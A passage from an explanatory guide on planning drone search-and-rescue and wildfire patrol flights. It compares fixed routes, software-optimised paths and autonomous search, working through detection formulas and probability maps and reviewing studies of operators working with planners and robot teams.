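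Trees add much more time. For medium or dense vegetation, the Norwegian method overlaps neighbouring strips by 50%, so the drone sees all the ground from two opposite directions. With strips 60 metres wide, the tracks are then 30 metres apart, and covering a square kilometre takes 33 tracks instead of 20. Where the vegetation is thickest, a second grid at right angles brings the total to 66.

### Revisit times on patrol

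A patrol planner needs to work out the time between visits to each point, which is the loop's length divided by the drones' speed and by the number of drones. Suppose the fire service patrols a 6-kilometre loop around the driest part of the forest. At 10 metres per second, one drone passes each point every 10 minutes, and two evenly spaced drones pass it every 5 minutes.

If the second drone follows two minutes behind the first, the gaps between passes alternate between two and eight minutes, and a fire that starts at a random moment burns for an average of 3.4 minutes before a camera passes. With even spacing, the average is 2.5 minutes.

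The calculation also holds only if a drone is always in the air. A drone that can fly for 25 minutes must land after two laps, so a continuous patrol needs a fresh aircraft every 20 minutes for each position on the loop. If the drone flies out and back along a 3-kilometre line instead of around a loop, it passes the middle every 5 minutes but each end only every 10.

### The case for a fixed route

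A fixed route is predictable, so the commander can see on the map where the drone will be in ten minutes, which helps when a helicopter needs the same airspace. The route is also easy to explain to a ground team or a family ("we have covered everything east of the stream"). Anyone can check it by laying the flight log over the plan and looking for missing tracks. After a battery change, the next flight starts where the last one stopped.

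Automating the search patterns should also let the operator pay more attention to the video. Nilsen reports that trainees struggled to fly the patterns by hand while staying alert to the video, especially in the sector search, and expects automation to help.

The Norwegian police's results are encouraging, though they don't isolate the effect of the patterns. In the trial period, before the police adopted these techniques, drones found 6 missing people, or 0.11 per pilot per year. In 2023, after a national rollout with the new techniques, they found 63, or 0.88 per pilot. Nilsen calls the link anecdotal because the police had also started selecting pilots for vigilance and spatial ability, bought better thermal cameras and begun flying beyond visual line of sight, and may have received more requests for help. Pilots can also fly these patterns by hand, so the figures are better evidence for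 systematic searching than for autopilots.

A fixed route does well on the tracing part of meaningful human control, since one person drew it and can explain it, but it does badly on tracking, because after takeoff the route responds to new reasons only if somebody changes it.

### A rescue team that rarely used the automatic patterns

In *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety*, Ray, Singer and Ahmed (2022) studied 114 incidents at which the Boulder Emergency Squad, a non-profit rescue team in Colorado, flew drones between April 2016 and December 2021. They drew on detailed logs, interviews with rescuers and their own experience as first responders.

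The team often used automatic flight to photograph crime and accident scenes, where full coverage matters and nothing moves. It rarely used waypoints or parallel tracks in searches, and it never used autonomous functions in wildfires. Setting up a pattern took too long, and the assigned areas contained different kinds of ground. A missing person is more likely to be sheltering in a ditch than lying in the field beside it, and the ditch needs a slower flight and a different angle. In the mountains, the software also couldn't keep the drone at a steady height above the ground.

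One automatic function, return-to-home, did become popular. Pilots on several incidents pressed the button when nothing was wrong, just to bring the aircraft back. Ray and colleagues think such functions succeed because they fit into ordinary manual flying and pilots can use or ignore them.

They advise researchers to work less on sophisticated autonomy that is meant to perform immediately with minimal supervision, which they consider brittle. They would prefer software to handle basic piloting, so that the pilot can move around, follow the incident and have less to do. The pilot should have an intuitive way to tell the aircraft what they want in any type of incident. They see a similarly limited role for computer vision, which could flag odd colours, shapes or heat signatures for the operator to check.

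The review covers one team flying one manufacturer's drones, mostly in difficult terrain. It doesn't compare searches with and without automatic patterns, so it can't show that flying by hand found more people. But it is good evidence of what a busy crew will bother to use, and an agency should time how long a pattern takes to set up before buying software for it.

### How fixed routes fail, and the signs to look for

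Hills are the easiest problem to underestimate. Many plans hold the drone at a constant height above its take-off point. If the ground rises by 30 metres under a drone flying at 60, the strip shrinks from 69 metres to 35 while the tracks stay 55 metres apart, so the camera misses more than a third of the ground. The 20% overlap is used up by a rise of only 12 metres. The sign is a height above ground that changes along a track or, after the flight, bare stripes when the crew plots what the camera actually saw on a terrain map. (A map that only shades in the planned strips will look perfect.)

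Civil Air Patrol's remedy is to raise the overlap to 75% or more where the ground height changes a lot. Covering the square kilometre then takes 55 tracks and nearly two hours at 8 metres per second. Using software that follows an elevation map takes less flying time, if the map is accurate. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) lists managing altitude and adapting to mountainous terrain among the opportunities for AI path planning.

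A fixed pattern also spends as much time on unlikely ground as on likely ground. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the walker is in the quarter of the square nearest a stream, and the drone starts on the far side. It flies for about 30 minutes before it reaches that quarter. The crew can spot this problem by comparing the share of ground searched with the chance that the walker is in that ground. Halfway through this flight, the drone has covered 50% of the ground, but the chance that the walker is in that half is only 27%.

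The Norwegian police reduce the waste by ordering their patterns according to statistics on where lost people are found. They start around the last known position, continue along paths and streams, and then check places such as cabins. Software can plan this order in finer detail, and in experiments people who shared the planning with software have outperformed those using simple patterns.

Plans also become outdated when a clue arrives. During a wildfire response in August 2020, the Boulder team had sent a drone to watch one lightning fire when a ground crew reported a third strike. The team redirected the drone, which found a fire about 3 metres across, and the commander sent people to it. A drone flying a fixed pattern would have carried on until somebody stopped it and made a new plan. The drone crew can measure this weakness as the time between a radio message and the drone's change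 of course. Repeatedly pausing the plan to fly by hand is another sign of the problem.

Better software can shorten the delay. In *Designing planning and control interfaces to support user collaboration with flying robots*, people using an interface with an interactive timeline and three-dimensional waypoints responded better to sudden changes in the task than people using ordinary waypoint supervision or joysticks.

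A regular patrol route can become a weakness. The schedule has no effect on when lightning strikes, but an arsonist who watches the drone pass knows that there are ten minutes until it returns. A cluster of incidents just after the drone passes is a sign that someone is exploiting the schedule. If 20 fires started at random times, about 10 should fall in the first half of the gap between visits, and 17 or more would fall there by chance less than once in 700 times. Waiting a random 0 to 10 minutes between laps makes the drone harder to predict, but it increases the average gap from 10 minutes to 15.

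### Do waypoint operators need to learn to steer?

An agency that buys waypoint drones may hope to save on pilot training. In *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested how training and the level of autonomy affect the way people control a drone. The set-up below comes from Duke University's *Experimental Overview*, which appears to be the plan for the same experiment.

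The researchers planned to recruit 36 people from the university and divide them into three groups. One group trained and took the test with joysticks. Another trained with both joysticks and waypoints and took the test with waypoints. The third used only waypoints for both. The training had six modules, with quizzes and practice flights, but according to Duke University's *Training Overview*, the waypoint-only group skipped the modules on navigation and emergency handling.

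For the test, participants imagined that an earthquake had damaged a nuclear reactor. They flew a drone through the building to a control panel, read it and flew the drone back. After they took the reading, they heard an explosion and the researchers changed the layout, so the drone couldn't return the way it had come. The researchers planned to record flight times, the accuracy of the reading and any crashes. They expected participants to do better with waypoints than with joysticks in normal conditions, and expected those with both kinds of training to do best after the explosion.

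Participants using the waypoint interface completed the task more often than those using joysticks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Twelve people per group would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect. For instance, if nine of twelve succeeded in one group and six of twelve in the other, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 40% of the time.

More surprisingly, Zhou and colleagues found that people who had learned both methods were worse at choosing the right control action at the right time than people who had learned only waypoints. They analysed participants' actions with hidden Markov models, which infer a few underlying strategies from a sequence of actions and estimate how people switch between them. Kim (2018), one of the co-authors, also reports in the thesis *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*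 that the group trained in both did unexpectedly poorly, and suggests that extra training can degrade existing skills. One possible reason is that the waypoint app still offered joysticks in its inspection mode, so people who had practised with them had more ways to make each move and more chances to pick the wrong one.

*The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports a related experiment in which people searched for targets with different amounts of automation and training. Skill training didn't change how long the search took, but novices who received it misclassified more targets when software was picking them out. More experienced operators misclassified significantly fewer targets when the software was wrong.

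These results don't justify dropping manual training. The Duke experiment tested people after only a short course, and *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training* points to a growing body of research on the drawbacks of automation, including complacency. A waypoint crew also needs someone who can fly the drone manually when the plan goes wrong. The results suggest that operators need to practise switching between the two methods as well as learning each one. An instructor could radio in a clue halfway through a parallel-track search, then time how long the operator takes to pause the plan, fly manually to inspect the spot and resume on the correct track.

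## Letting software plan the path under the operator's constraints

With an optimised path, the operator sets a goal and limits, and software plans the route. The operator then either accepts the route or changes the goal or limits and asks for another. The route is a list of waypoints, so any drone that can fly a fixed route can also fly an optimised path.

### What the planner works from

The program that computes the route, usually called the planner, needs a probability map, a detection model and a flight-time budget.

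A probability map divides the search area into cells and gives the chance that the missing person is in each one. The chances should add up to a little less than 100%, because the person may have left the area. The US Coast Guard has made such maps by computer since 1974, according to *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* by Kratzke, Stone and Frost. For a search at sea, software can simulate many objects drifting with the wind and current, then count how many end up in each cell.

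On land, the map needs a model of how lost people behave. Scientific American's *Rescue Drones Need to Learn How Lost Humans Think* describes a mathematical model that used records of past cases to generate paths a lost person might take. *Multi-UAV Search and Rescue in Wilderness Using Smart Agent-Based Probability Models* (2024) also simulates lost people, and its map changes as the search goes on, which matters if the person is still walking.

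The detection model gives the chance that the camera will reveal a person who is in a cell, depending on the ground and how long the drone spends there. The budget is the battery time left after subtracting the flights out and back and a reserve. Operators can add their own constraints, such as a point where the route must end, a time limit for one part of the moor or a zone the drone must avoid.

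### The formula behind the detection model

Planners often use a formula that dates back to the 1940s, when the US Navy was looking for better ways to find submarines:

chance of detection = 1 − exp(−WvT/A)

Here v is the drone's speed, T is the time it spends searching, A is the size of the area, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. W is the sweep width, which is the width of the strip the camera films multiplied by the fraction of people in it that the camera reveals. A camera that films a 69-metre strip and reveals 72% of the people in it has a sweep width of about 50 metres.

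The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the formula by dividing a flight of length L (speed multiplied by time) into n short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so it has a WL/(nA) chance of passing over the person. The chance that all n pieces miss the person is (1 − WL/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−WL/A) as the pieces get shorter.

The derivation assumes that she stays still, that she is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and that the pieces of the path fall at random, so the drone covers some ground twice and misses some. A drone on parallel tracks should do better than the formula predicts. If the drone sweeps an area equal to A, the formula gives a 63% chance of detection, the model behind many rescue manuals gives 79%, and a perfect sensor on perfectly spaced tracks would give 100%.

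The formula is therefore a cautious estimate for an organised search. The U.S. Coast Guard document suggests it may even be the most realistic estimate, because navigation errors and poor conditions make real searches more random than planned. But a route that consistently misses the same ground, such as the bare stripes left where a hillside rises under the drone, can do worse than the formula predicts.

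### Dividing an hour between open ground and a wood

Suppose a crew has enough batteries for 60 minutes of searching at 8 metres per second. The map shows two areas of 0.5 square kilometres each. One is open, with a 60% chance that the missing person is there and a sweep width of 50 metres. The other is wooded, with a 30% chance and a sweep width of 20 metres. There is a 10% chance that the person is in neither area.

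At the start, searching the open ground raises the chance of success by 2.9 percentage points per minute, and searching the wood raises it by only 0.6. The return from the open ground falls as the drone covers more of it, and after about 34 minutes it equals the return from the wood. From then on, the best plan keeps the two returns equal by spending about two and a half minutes in the wood for every minute in the open. The last 26 minutes therefore divide into about 7 in the open and 19 in the wood. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the same principle for any number of areas, with effort always going where the rate of return is currently highest.

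The best split is about 41 minutes in the open and 19 in the wood. The formula gives an 86% chance of spotting her if she is in the open and 30% if she is in the wood, so the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 61%. Searching each area for 30 minutes would give 59%. The two-point gain matters when a life is at stake, but it is small for the amount of calculation involved.

If the hour's flight finds nothing, the crew has to update the map before flying again. The chance that she is in the wood rises from 30% to 53%, the open ground drops to 21%, and "everywhere else" rises to 26%. A crew that reuses the old map will send the drone back to ground it has already searched well.

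### What a wrong map costs

Suppose someone swapped the two probabilities when entering them, so the chance is really 30% in the open and 60% in the wood. The table shows how well four ways of dividing the hour would work with a correct map and with the reversed one.

| Minutes in the open / in the wood | Chance of success if the map is right | Chance of success if the map is reversed |
|---|---|---|
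| 41 / 19 | 61% | 44% |
| 35 / 25 | 60% | 47% |
| 30 / 30 | 59% | 49% |
| 20 / 40 | 53% | 51% |

The optimised split gains 2 points over equal time if the map is right and loses 5 if the map is reversed. If those are the only two possibilities, the optimised split is better only if the crew is at least 73% sure that the map is right. The screen would show 61% in both cases, because the planner calculates that figure from the map.

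Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, makes the same point more generally with small examples, some with just two cells. The best plan for a given map can have a lower true chance of success than some other plan at every moment of the search. Hong also argues that no method can find the plan with the highest true chance throughout. Finding it would require knowing where the person is. When searchers disagree about the map, averaging their maps and planning once can also be worse than planning for each map and blending the plans.

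However, Hong proves that with unlimited time, the true chance of success approaches 100% even if the map is poor. The two areas above show the effect, although success there cannot exceed the 90% that the map covers. With four hours of searching, a plan based on the reversed map would succeed 86% of the time, compared with 87% for one based on the right map. A wrong map is therefore most harmful in short flights, which are the kind drones make.

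Dantas, Shiguemori and Chaves (2026), in *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers*, measured how errors in the map of likely victim locations affected simulated searches. With an exact map, their planner found 52% of the victims. Heavy random errors cut that to 41%, which was still better than the 38% it found with no map. With a map that was badly wrong in a consistent direction, it found only 20%. A consistent error does more harm because it draws the whole route away from the likely places, many of which still stand out on a map with random errors.

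The route follows from the map, so an operator who approves the route without looking at the map has very little control over the search. To check the map, someone who knows the case, ideally the incident commander, can take a few minutes to write down the three or four most likely places before seeing it, and then compare. If the two differ, the commander finds out why before anyone plans a route. The crew can also run the planner on a second plausible map and look for a route that does reasonably well on both, such as the 35/25 split in the table. If nobody can defend any map, Dantas and colleagues' results support treating all the ground as equally likely.

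### Why planners settle for a good route

Finding the best path through a grid is much harder than dividing time between two areas, because the drone has to fly over the ground between the cells worth searching. If it can move to any of four neighbouring cells at each step, a 40-step flight has about a trillion trillion possible routes. The planner also can't add up fixed scores for the cells, because a cell is worth less once the drone has looked at it. Computer scientists know of no method for this type of problem that is always fast as the map grows.

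Most planners therefore start from a reasonable route, change it repeatedly, and keep the changes that help. They stop when time runs out, usually with no estimate of how far their route is from the best one. A common weakness is getting stuck on the nearest cluster of likely cells and missing a better one further away.

Dantas and colleagues compared this approach with an exact solver, a program that can prove a route is the best, and gave both methods two minutes. On maps with 10 points to visit, the exact solver always succeeded, and their planner found equally good routes. On maps with 100 points, the exact solver proved its answer in only four of eight cases. In one of the other four, its route was almost four times as long as their planner's.

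For some smaller problems, a planner can guarantee how close its route is to the best one. Mugford and Gammell (2025), in *ASAR*, present such a planner for one aircraft and let the user choose the margin. It keeps an optimistic estimate of how good each unfinished route could be, and stops when none could beat the current route by more than that margin. In four simulated searches at sea, it found routes guaranteed to be within 10% of the best in about a tenth of a second, and the best route in under 36 seconds. On average, its best routes cut the time a target stayed undetected during the flight by 39%, compared with parallel tracks laid out by a certified search planner.

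Mugford and Gammell also dropped a manikin into Lake Ontario and let it drift for an hour. A drone flying the planned route reached it in 150 seconds. This is a good sign, but it was a single trial with a good model of the drift, and the guarantee covers only the route's score on the map used to plan it.

The choice of goal can matter more than the quality of the planner. In one of Dantas and colleagues' simulations, a single drone found 80% of the victims when the planner had to collect as much probability as possible within the battery limit. When the planner instead had to keep the distance short while covering at least 10% of the probability, the drone circled ground that took little flying to cover and found 5% of the victims. An operator might easily choose the second goal to save battery, so the operator should check the chance of success as well as the distance before accepting a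 route.

### Students, a planner and two lost-person maps

In *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning*, Lin and Goodrich (2015) tested whether people plan better with such software. Twenty-six college students each planned 60-minute search flights in two scenarios, using three methods. In the simpler scenario, the students had only a probability map. The harder one came from a real search for an elderly couple in Virginia and added a second map showing where vegetation would make people difficult to see.

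With the manual method, students used the arrow keys to steer a simulated drone, which was sped up so that an hour's flight took two minutes. With the pattern method, they joined spirals, parallel tracks and straight lines. With operator-constrained planning, they could choose an endpoint, and they used a slider to set how many minutes the planner could use. The suggested path changed as the slider moved. Once a student approved a segment, the next one started from its endpoint.

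Students had five minutes per flight, and simple questions in a group chat interrupted them about four times a minute. Their score was the probability the path collected, as a percentage of the best result anyone achieved in that scenario.

| | Manual | Patterns | Operator-constrained planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 59.4% | 72.8% | 94.6% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, unweighted) | 61.5 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
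| Chat questions missed | 53% | 57% | 55% |

The lead in score was large and held in both scenarios. Workload was about 12 points lower than with manual steering but no lower than with patterns, and there was no real difference between the methods on the chat task. Students seem to have become absorbed in building routes out of segments, so they didn't use the time the software saved them to watch the chat.

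Without any human input, the planner scored 96.1% in the simpler scenario and 78.3% in the harder one. Most students working with it beat those scores, 23 of 26 in the simpler scenario and 24 in the harder one. Yet one endpoint was enough for the planner to reach 99.5% and 98.6% in the best of three tries, scores that few students matched. Almost 90% of the students gave it more than one input.

Lin and Goodrich also tested a stronger but slower algorithm. It did slightly worse than the students and the planner together in the simpler scenario, but beat them by about 5 points in the harder one. Lin and Goodrich concluded that better planning might matter more than interactive planning.

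This is to be expected because the students and the planner had the same maps, and the score was also based on those maps, so the students had no extra knowledge to contribute. They could only make up for the planner's weaknesses, and a better planner has fewer of them. A rescuer who has just spoken to the missing person's sister does know something that isn't on the map, but the experiment didn't let anyone use that kind of knowledge. Its results are therefore good evidence for using a planner, but weak evidence about what an experienced operator adds.

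Sixty-nine percent of students preferred the pattern method, although 65% recognised that operator-constrained planning performed best. Patterns were the only method with an undo button, and 58% of students found them the easiest to use. Every student did better with the planner than with patterns, but 27% said that patterns had produced their best paths.

The experiment ended when the plan was finished. Nobody flew the route, watched live video, received a new clue or had to notice that the drone was off course, so the experiment did not test oversight in flight. *Supporting Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Lin, Roscheck and colleagues, 2010) reports a field demonstration of an earlier system from the same group, in which a real searcher flew the drone after minimal training and found a simulated missing person. That demonstration had no comparison group.

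### Rescuers with a paper map, and planners that take instructions

Ray, Laouar and colleagues came closer to testing what rescuers know (*Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search*, 2023). They gave five members of the Boulder Emergency Squad the case of a missing fly-fisherman whose car was at a trailhead. On a paper map, the rescuers marked features to prioritise, sketched areas with labels such as "inside" or "near", and added points to visit or avoid. Software combined these marks with data on trails, streams, buildings and trees to estimate how much each rescuer would value each cell of the map. A planner then used the estimates to guide a simulated drone.

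Over 400 simulated searches per rescuer, the planner found the fisherman 57.6% of the time. The comparison method used the same marks the way current drones would, by visiting the marked points, flying parallel tracks over the sketched areas and then covering the rest. It found him 39.1% of the time. The planner did better with every rescuer's input.

This supports Lin and Goodrich's main finding in a test that used rescuers and placed targets according to an expert's judgement instead of the planner's own map. With the same planner, one rescuer's marks led to success 75% of the time and another's only 44%. That gap is wider than the average gain from using the planner, so the choice of rescuer may matter as much as the choice of software. The test can't show how much the marks helped overall, because the planner never ran without them.

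The rescuers made their marks before the simulated flights, so this experiment didn't test oversight in flight either. Dantas and colleagues' results suggest that an agency loses little by planning before take-off. Their simulated drones found 59% of the victims when they followed a route fixed in advance from an exact map, and 56% when the planner kept revising the route, a difference that could be due to chance. Computing time was fixed, so each revision used new information but left less time to work on the route. The result could easily change if the map were poor or if clues arrived during the flight.

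Some newer planners accept instructions in ordinary language, using the type of model behind chatbots. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), an operator who gets a weather alert can tell the system to avoid the northwest quadrant. People who planned manually sometimes tired and left gaps, but the system still needed human oversight when conditions changed unexpectedly. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a single instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. A study comparing this with manual waypoint planning, including how well people notice errors, is still only planned. Until there are results, an agency should check on a map how the software interpreted each instruction.

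### When the operator and the planner pull in different directions

Some of Lin and Goodrich's students struggled with the planner. A student would place the endpoint in an area because it looked important, and the planner would suggest a path that kept the drone elsewhere for most of the flight and reached the endpoint only in the last few minutes. That path scored higher, but it wasn't what the student wanted. The slider was the only way to force a change, so students pushed it back and forth while the suggested path kept changing abruptly.

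The planner was doing what its inputs required. An endpoint fixes where the drone finishes but doesn't change how likely the person is to be there. An operator who has learned that the missing person hates open ground should therefore change the map, and the planner will then send the drone to the wood. Constraints on the route are better for things the map can't represent, such as a helicopter's landing area or a promise to the family to look around a particular hut.

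Several remedies would take little work. An undo button lets operators try an idea without losing the rest of the plan, and Lin and Goodrich admitted that leaving it out was an oversight. Their students also asked for required points that the path must pass through. They could already do this by setting several endpoints in a row, but evidently that wasn't obvious. A required point should come with a minimum stay, or the planner may just route the drone straight over it.

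The most useful addition is probably a display of how much each of the operator's changes lowers the chance of success. Suppose the operator in the worked example insists on 30 minutes in the wood instead of 19. The screen could show that the chance of success falls from 61% to 59%, so the operator can decide whether local knowledge justifies losing two percentage points. If the drop were 20 points, either the operator would be making a serious mistake or the map would be wrong, and the crew should find out which before take-off. Some of Lin and Goodrich's students came to see why the planner's path differed from their own by watching how much probability it would collect, and a few appreciated routes they hadn't thought of.

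However, a display that shows only how well a route matches the operator's wishes can mislead. Ray and colleagues' planner balances the rescuer's preferences against finding the target. They warn that if the preferences carry too much weight, the drone will head for the preferred areas and ignore evidence about where the person is. On such a display, that route would still look excellent.

An agency should also ask which limits the software can break. While computing a route, Dantas and colleagues' planner penalizes routes that exceed the battery limit instead of rejecting them, because changing a route the drone can't fly may lead to a better one that it can. This is sensible as long as something checks the final route. Battery reserves and no-fly zones should be firm limits that the software checks again before take-off, while a preference for following streams can be met only partly.

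### Optimised patrol routes

A patrol planner usually tries to shorten either the longest gap between visits to any location or the average time a fire burns before a camera passes. These two goals can lead to quite different routes.

Suppose the fire service redraws its 6-kilometre loop as a figure of eight. One 3-kilometre loop passes a campsite, where 90% of fires start, and the other runs through quiet forest. A drone flying at 10 metres per second takes 5 minutes for each loop. If it alternates between them, it passes every point every 10 minutes, and a fire burns for an average of 5 minutes before the drone reaches it.

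To minimise the average, the planner should fly three laps of the busy loop for every lap of the quiet one. For loops of equal length, the best ratio of visits is roughly the square root of the ratio of the risks, and the busy loop's risk is nine times the quiet loop's. This schedule cuts the average to 4.4 minutes, but the quiet loop now goes 20 minutes between visits, which its residents may not accept.

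The duty officer could therefore add a constraint that no point goes more than 15 minutes without a visit. The planner would switch to two busy laps for every quiet one, and the average would rise by only about eight seconds, to 4.5 minutes. The limit is well worth having for so small an increase, but the officer would know that only if the software displayed the increase.

An arsonist can learn a fixed order of loops. Random waits between laps waste flying time, so it is better to randomise which loop comes next. The table compares three ways of flying three laps of a busy loop for every lap of a quiet one.

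| Order of laps | Average time a fire burns before a visit | Longest gap on the quiet loop | Chance that the drone revisits a point on the quiet loop within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three busy, one quiet, always in that order | 4.4 minutes | 20 minutes | 0% |
| The same four laps, shuffled each time | 4.6 minutes | 35 minutes | 19% |
| Each lap drawn at random, with a 75% chance of the busy loop | 5.5 minutes | No limit | 44% |

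With the fixed order, an arsonist who sees the drone pass the quiet loop can count on 20 minutes unobserved. Shuffling removes that certainty and adds only about 14 seconds to the average. Choosing every lap at random is even harder to exploit, but about one gap in ten on the quiet loop would be longer than 40 minutes. For a fire service that worries about both arson and lightning, shuffling is probably the better compromise.

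Past fires are poor predictors of where an arsonist who adapts to the patrol will strike. Planners can instead assume that the arsonist knows how often the drone guards each place and will strike where the expected damage is highest. Suppose a fire would do three units of damage at a sawmill and one at a barn, and the drone's presence at either place would prevent it. If the drone always guards the sawmill, the arsonist burns the barn and does one unit of damage. If the drone chooses at random, guarding the sawmill 75% of the time and the barn 25%, the expected damage is 0.75 units wherever the arsonist goes. No other split gives a lower expected damage against an arsonist who knows the odds.

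All the experiments described above were about searches, so these patrol figures are calculated, not measured in the field. Randomising also makes supervision harder. With a fixed route, the operator can tell at a glance that the drone is in the wrong place, but a drone on a random route could be on either loop. The duty officer can't approve each lap in advance, so the approval has to cover the loops, the odds and the longest acceptable gap. The control station should show the next lap before the drone starts it, and the log should record each draw so someone can later check whether an odd-looking lap was due to chance or a fault. Where the only threat is lightning, a fixed order is easier to supervise and finds fires sooner.

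## Letting the aircraft search on its own

An optimised path is based on what the crew knew when it planned the flight. In autonomous search, the software keeps replanning the route during the flight, because each area the camera films changes the odds of finding the target in the rest. An agency can let the software choose where the drone flies, interpret what it films, or both. There is much stronger evidence for letting it choose the route.

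### Once around the search loop

In the moorland search, there is a 10% chance that the walker is on any given one of the three open slopes, and an 80% chance that the camera would spot her if she is there. For the small wood, the chances are 15% that she is there and 20% that the camera would spot her if so.

The drone searches the first slope and finds nothing, so the software updates the probability map. The chance that she is on that slope falls from 10% to about 2%, while the chance rises to 11% for each of the other two slopes and 16% for the wood. Searching the second slope now has an 8.7% chance of finding her, compared with 3.3% for the wood, so the software sends the drone to the second slope.

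On the way, the camera films a rucksack at the edge of the wood. If a rucksack is five times as likely to turn up there when she is in the wood as when she is elsewhere, the probability that she is in the wood rises to 49%, and the probability for each unsearched slope falls to about 7%. Searching the wood now has a 9.9% chance of finding her, compared with 5.3% for a slope, so the drone changes course.

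The "five times" is a guess, though, and the decision depends on it. If it were below about 2.7, the drone would still go to the slope. To check why a drone changed course, an operator should therefore look at how much weight the software gave the clue.

Over the wood, the detection software picks out a warm shape that might be a person. The drone can circle to see it from other sides, which uses battery, or descend for a sharper picture, which brings the aircraft closer to the branches. It can alert the operator, which takes their attention away from something else. If the shape moves, the drone can follow it, which stops the search and affects the person on the ground much more than a single look does. Any new information from the drone or the operator goes into the map, and the loop starts again.

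### Which part to automate first

A research group in Pittsburgh studied this question with simulated ground robots that searched a cluttered building for victims. Lewis and Sycara review the experiments in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*.

*How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment with 45 participants in three groups. One group did the whole job of setting waypoints, watching the cameras and marking victims on a map. Another only explored. The third only looked for victims, while the robots followed paths recorded from the exploring group. Everyone worked with 4, 8 and 12 robots. People doing the whole job did better with 8 robots than with 4, but got worse at 12.

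In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) compared people who both explored and looked for victims with people who did only one of these tasks. With 12 robots, the people doing both found only half as many victims as those who just watched the cameras, but they explored about as much ground as those who only explored. If looking for victims had been the bottleneck, the group that only explored should have covered much more ground. Wang and colleagues concluded that navigation was the bottleneck and the best part to automate.

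A second experiment tested that advice with 60 two-person teams, each running 24 robots. Half the teams set waypoints and half used an automatic path planner. The planner teams covered about the same area but found more victims and marked their positions more accurately.

The timing results were more mixed. Planner teams marked victims sooner after they appeared on camera, but took longer to place them on the map after selecting a robot. Lewis and Sycara suggest that people who no longer had to steer watched the video more closely but knew less about where each robot was and which way it faced. Lewis, Lee and colleagues also warn in *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (2011) that automatic planning may weaken situation awareness even as it improves results.

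Automating the camera work went less well. In another experiment, robots took panoramas at chosen stops, and operators searched the stored pictures when they had time. With four robots, operators using live video marked more victims within 2 metres of their true position than those using panoramas. In a follow-up with up to 12 robots, both groups found similar numbers of victims, but the panorama group again marked their locations less precisely, possibly because operators with live video could drive closer for a better look.

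For a drone crew, these results favour automating the route and keeping a live picture. Wang and colleagues also recommend leaving identification to people, but the experiments support this less strongly because none of them tested software that recognised victims. The victims were also spread evenly through the building, so local knowledge about where to look was little help.

### Sixteen missions with and without an operator

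*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) is the best field comparison, and it comes from Australia. The researchers adapted the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA in which teams of robots searched tunnels and caves for objects. For four of their 16 missions, they analysed logs from earlier one-hour cave runs. Operators steered by hand for only 3.6% of the time in those runs, which raised the question of whether the robots needed operators at all.

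The other 12 missions compared giving the operator full control with letting the robots choose their own movements. Each mission lasted 30 minutes, on an outdoor course with tunnels, barriers and dead ends. Each course hid 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin standing in for a survivor. Two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, sent out three or four ground robots, some on tracks and some on legs. On every course, each operator did one mission of each kind, starting with full control.

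| Course and operator | Objects found with the operator directing | Objects found by robots moving on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects that their mission tables list as arriving after time ran out. The operators scored higher with or without those two, but most of the gap comes from one pair of missions. On course 2, an added obstacle left a narrow passage that the operator got robots past but the unaided robots did not. The scores were equal in three of the six pairs.

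Even when they had full control, the operators steered the robots for only about two minutes per mission. For 70% of the time they used what the team calls directed autonomy, in which the operator marks a region as a priority or assigns a task, and the robots work out which of them goes and how. With this help, the robots covered about 11% more ground and made their first find in 2 minutes 24 seconds on average, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds without it.

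Directing the robots also slowed the operators down. They took 103 seconds on average to look at a new detection and another 101 seconds to submit it, compared with 68 and 31 seconds when the robots moved on their own. The operators rated mental demand and effort significantly higher when they directed the robots.

Only the robots' movement was autonomous in the "full autonomy" missions. Their detectors produced many false alarms, so the operator had to confirm every find. In one of these missions, a robot detected a rope with 31 seconds left, but the operator didn't look at the picture until after the deadline. So the comparison can't show what would happen if software also judged what the robots had found.

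The evidence from ground robots applies only partly to drones. Operators helped most where robots got stuck, and a drone can fly over a barrel or a fence. However, a stuck ground robot can wait for help, while a drone in trouble has to land before its battery runs out. Staff with emergency stops walked behind every robot, which one operator said gave him one less thing to worry about, but nobody can walk behind a drone over a moor. The courses also contained many objects of known types, whereas a rescue drone may fly for an hour without passing the one person it is looking for.

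The operators had already searched the same course, with the objects in the same places, before they reviewed the autonomous runs, which may partly explain why they confirmed finds faster. There were also only two operators, both experts, so they can't represent a volunteer who flies once a month.

Still, the operators' comments fit the numbers. Both said they had become more willing to leave the robots alone, and one recalled an earlier cave run in which taking over had made robots roll over and break. A drone crew could probably start with the arrangement these operators settled on, in which a person occasionally marks where to look and software handles the rest of the movement.

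### What false alerts and missed people cost

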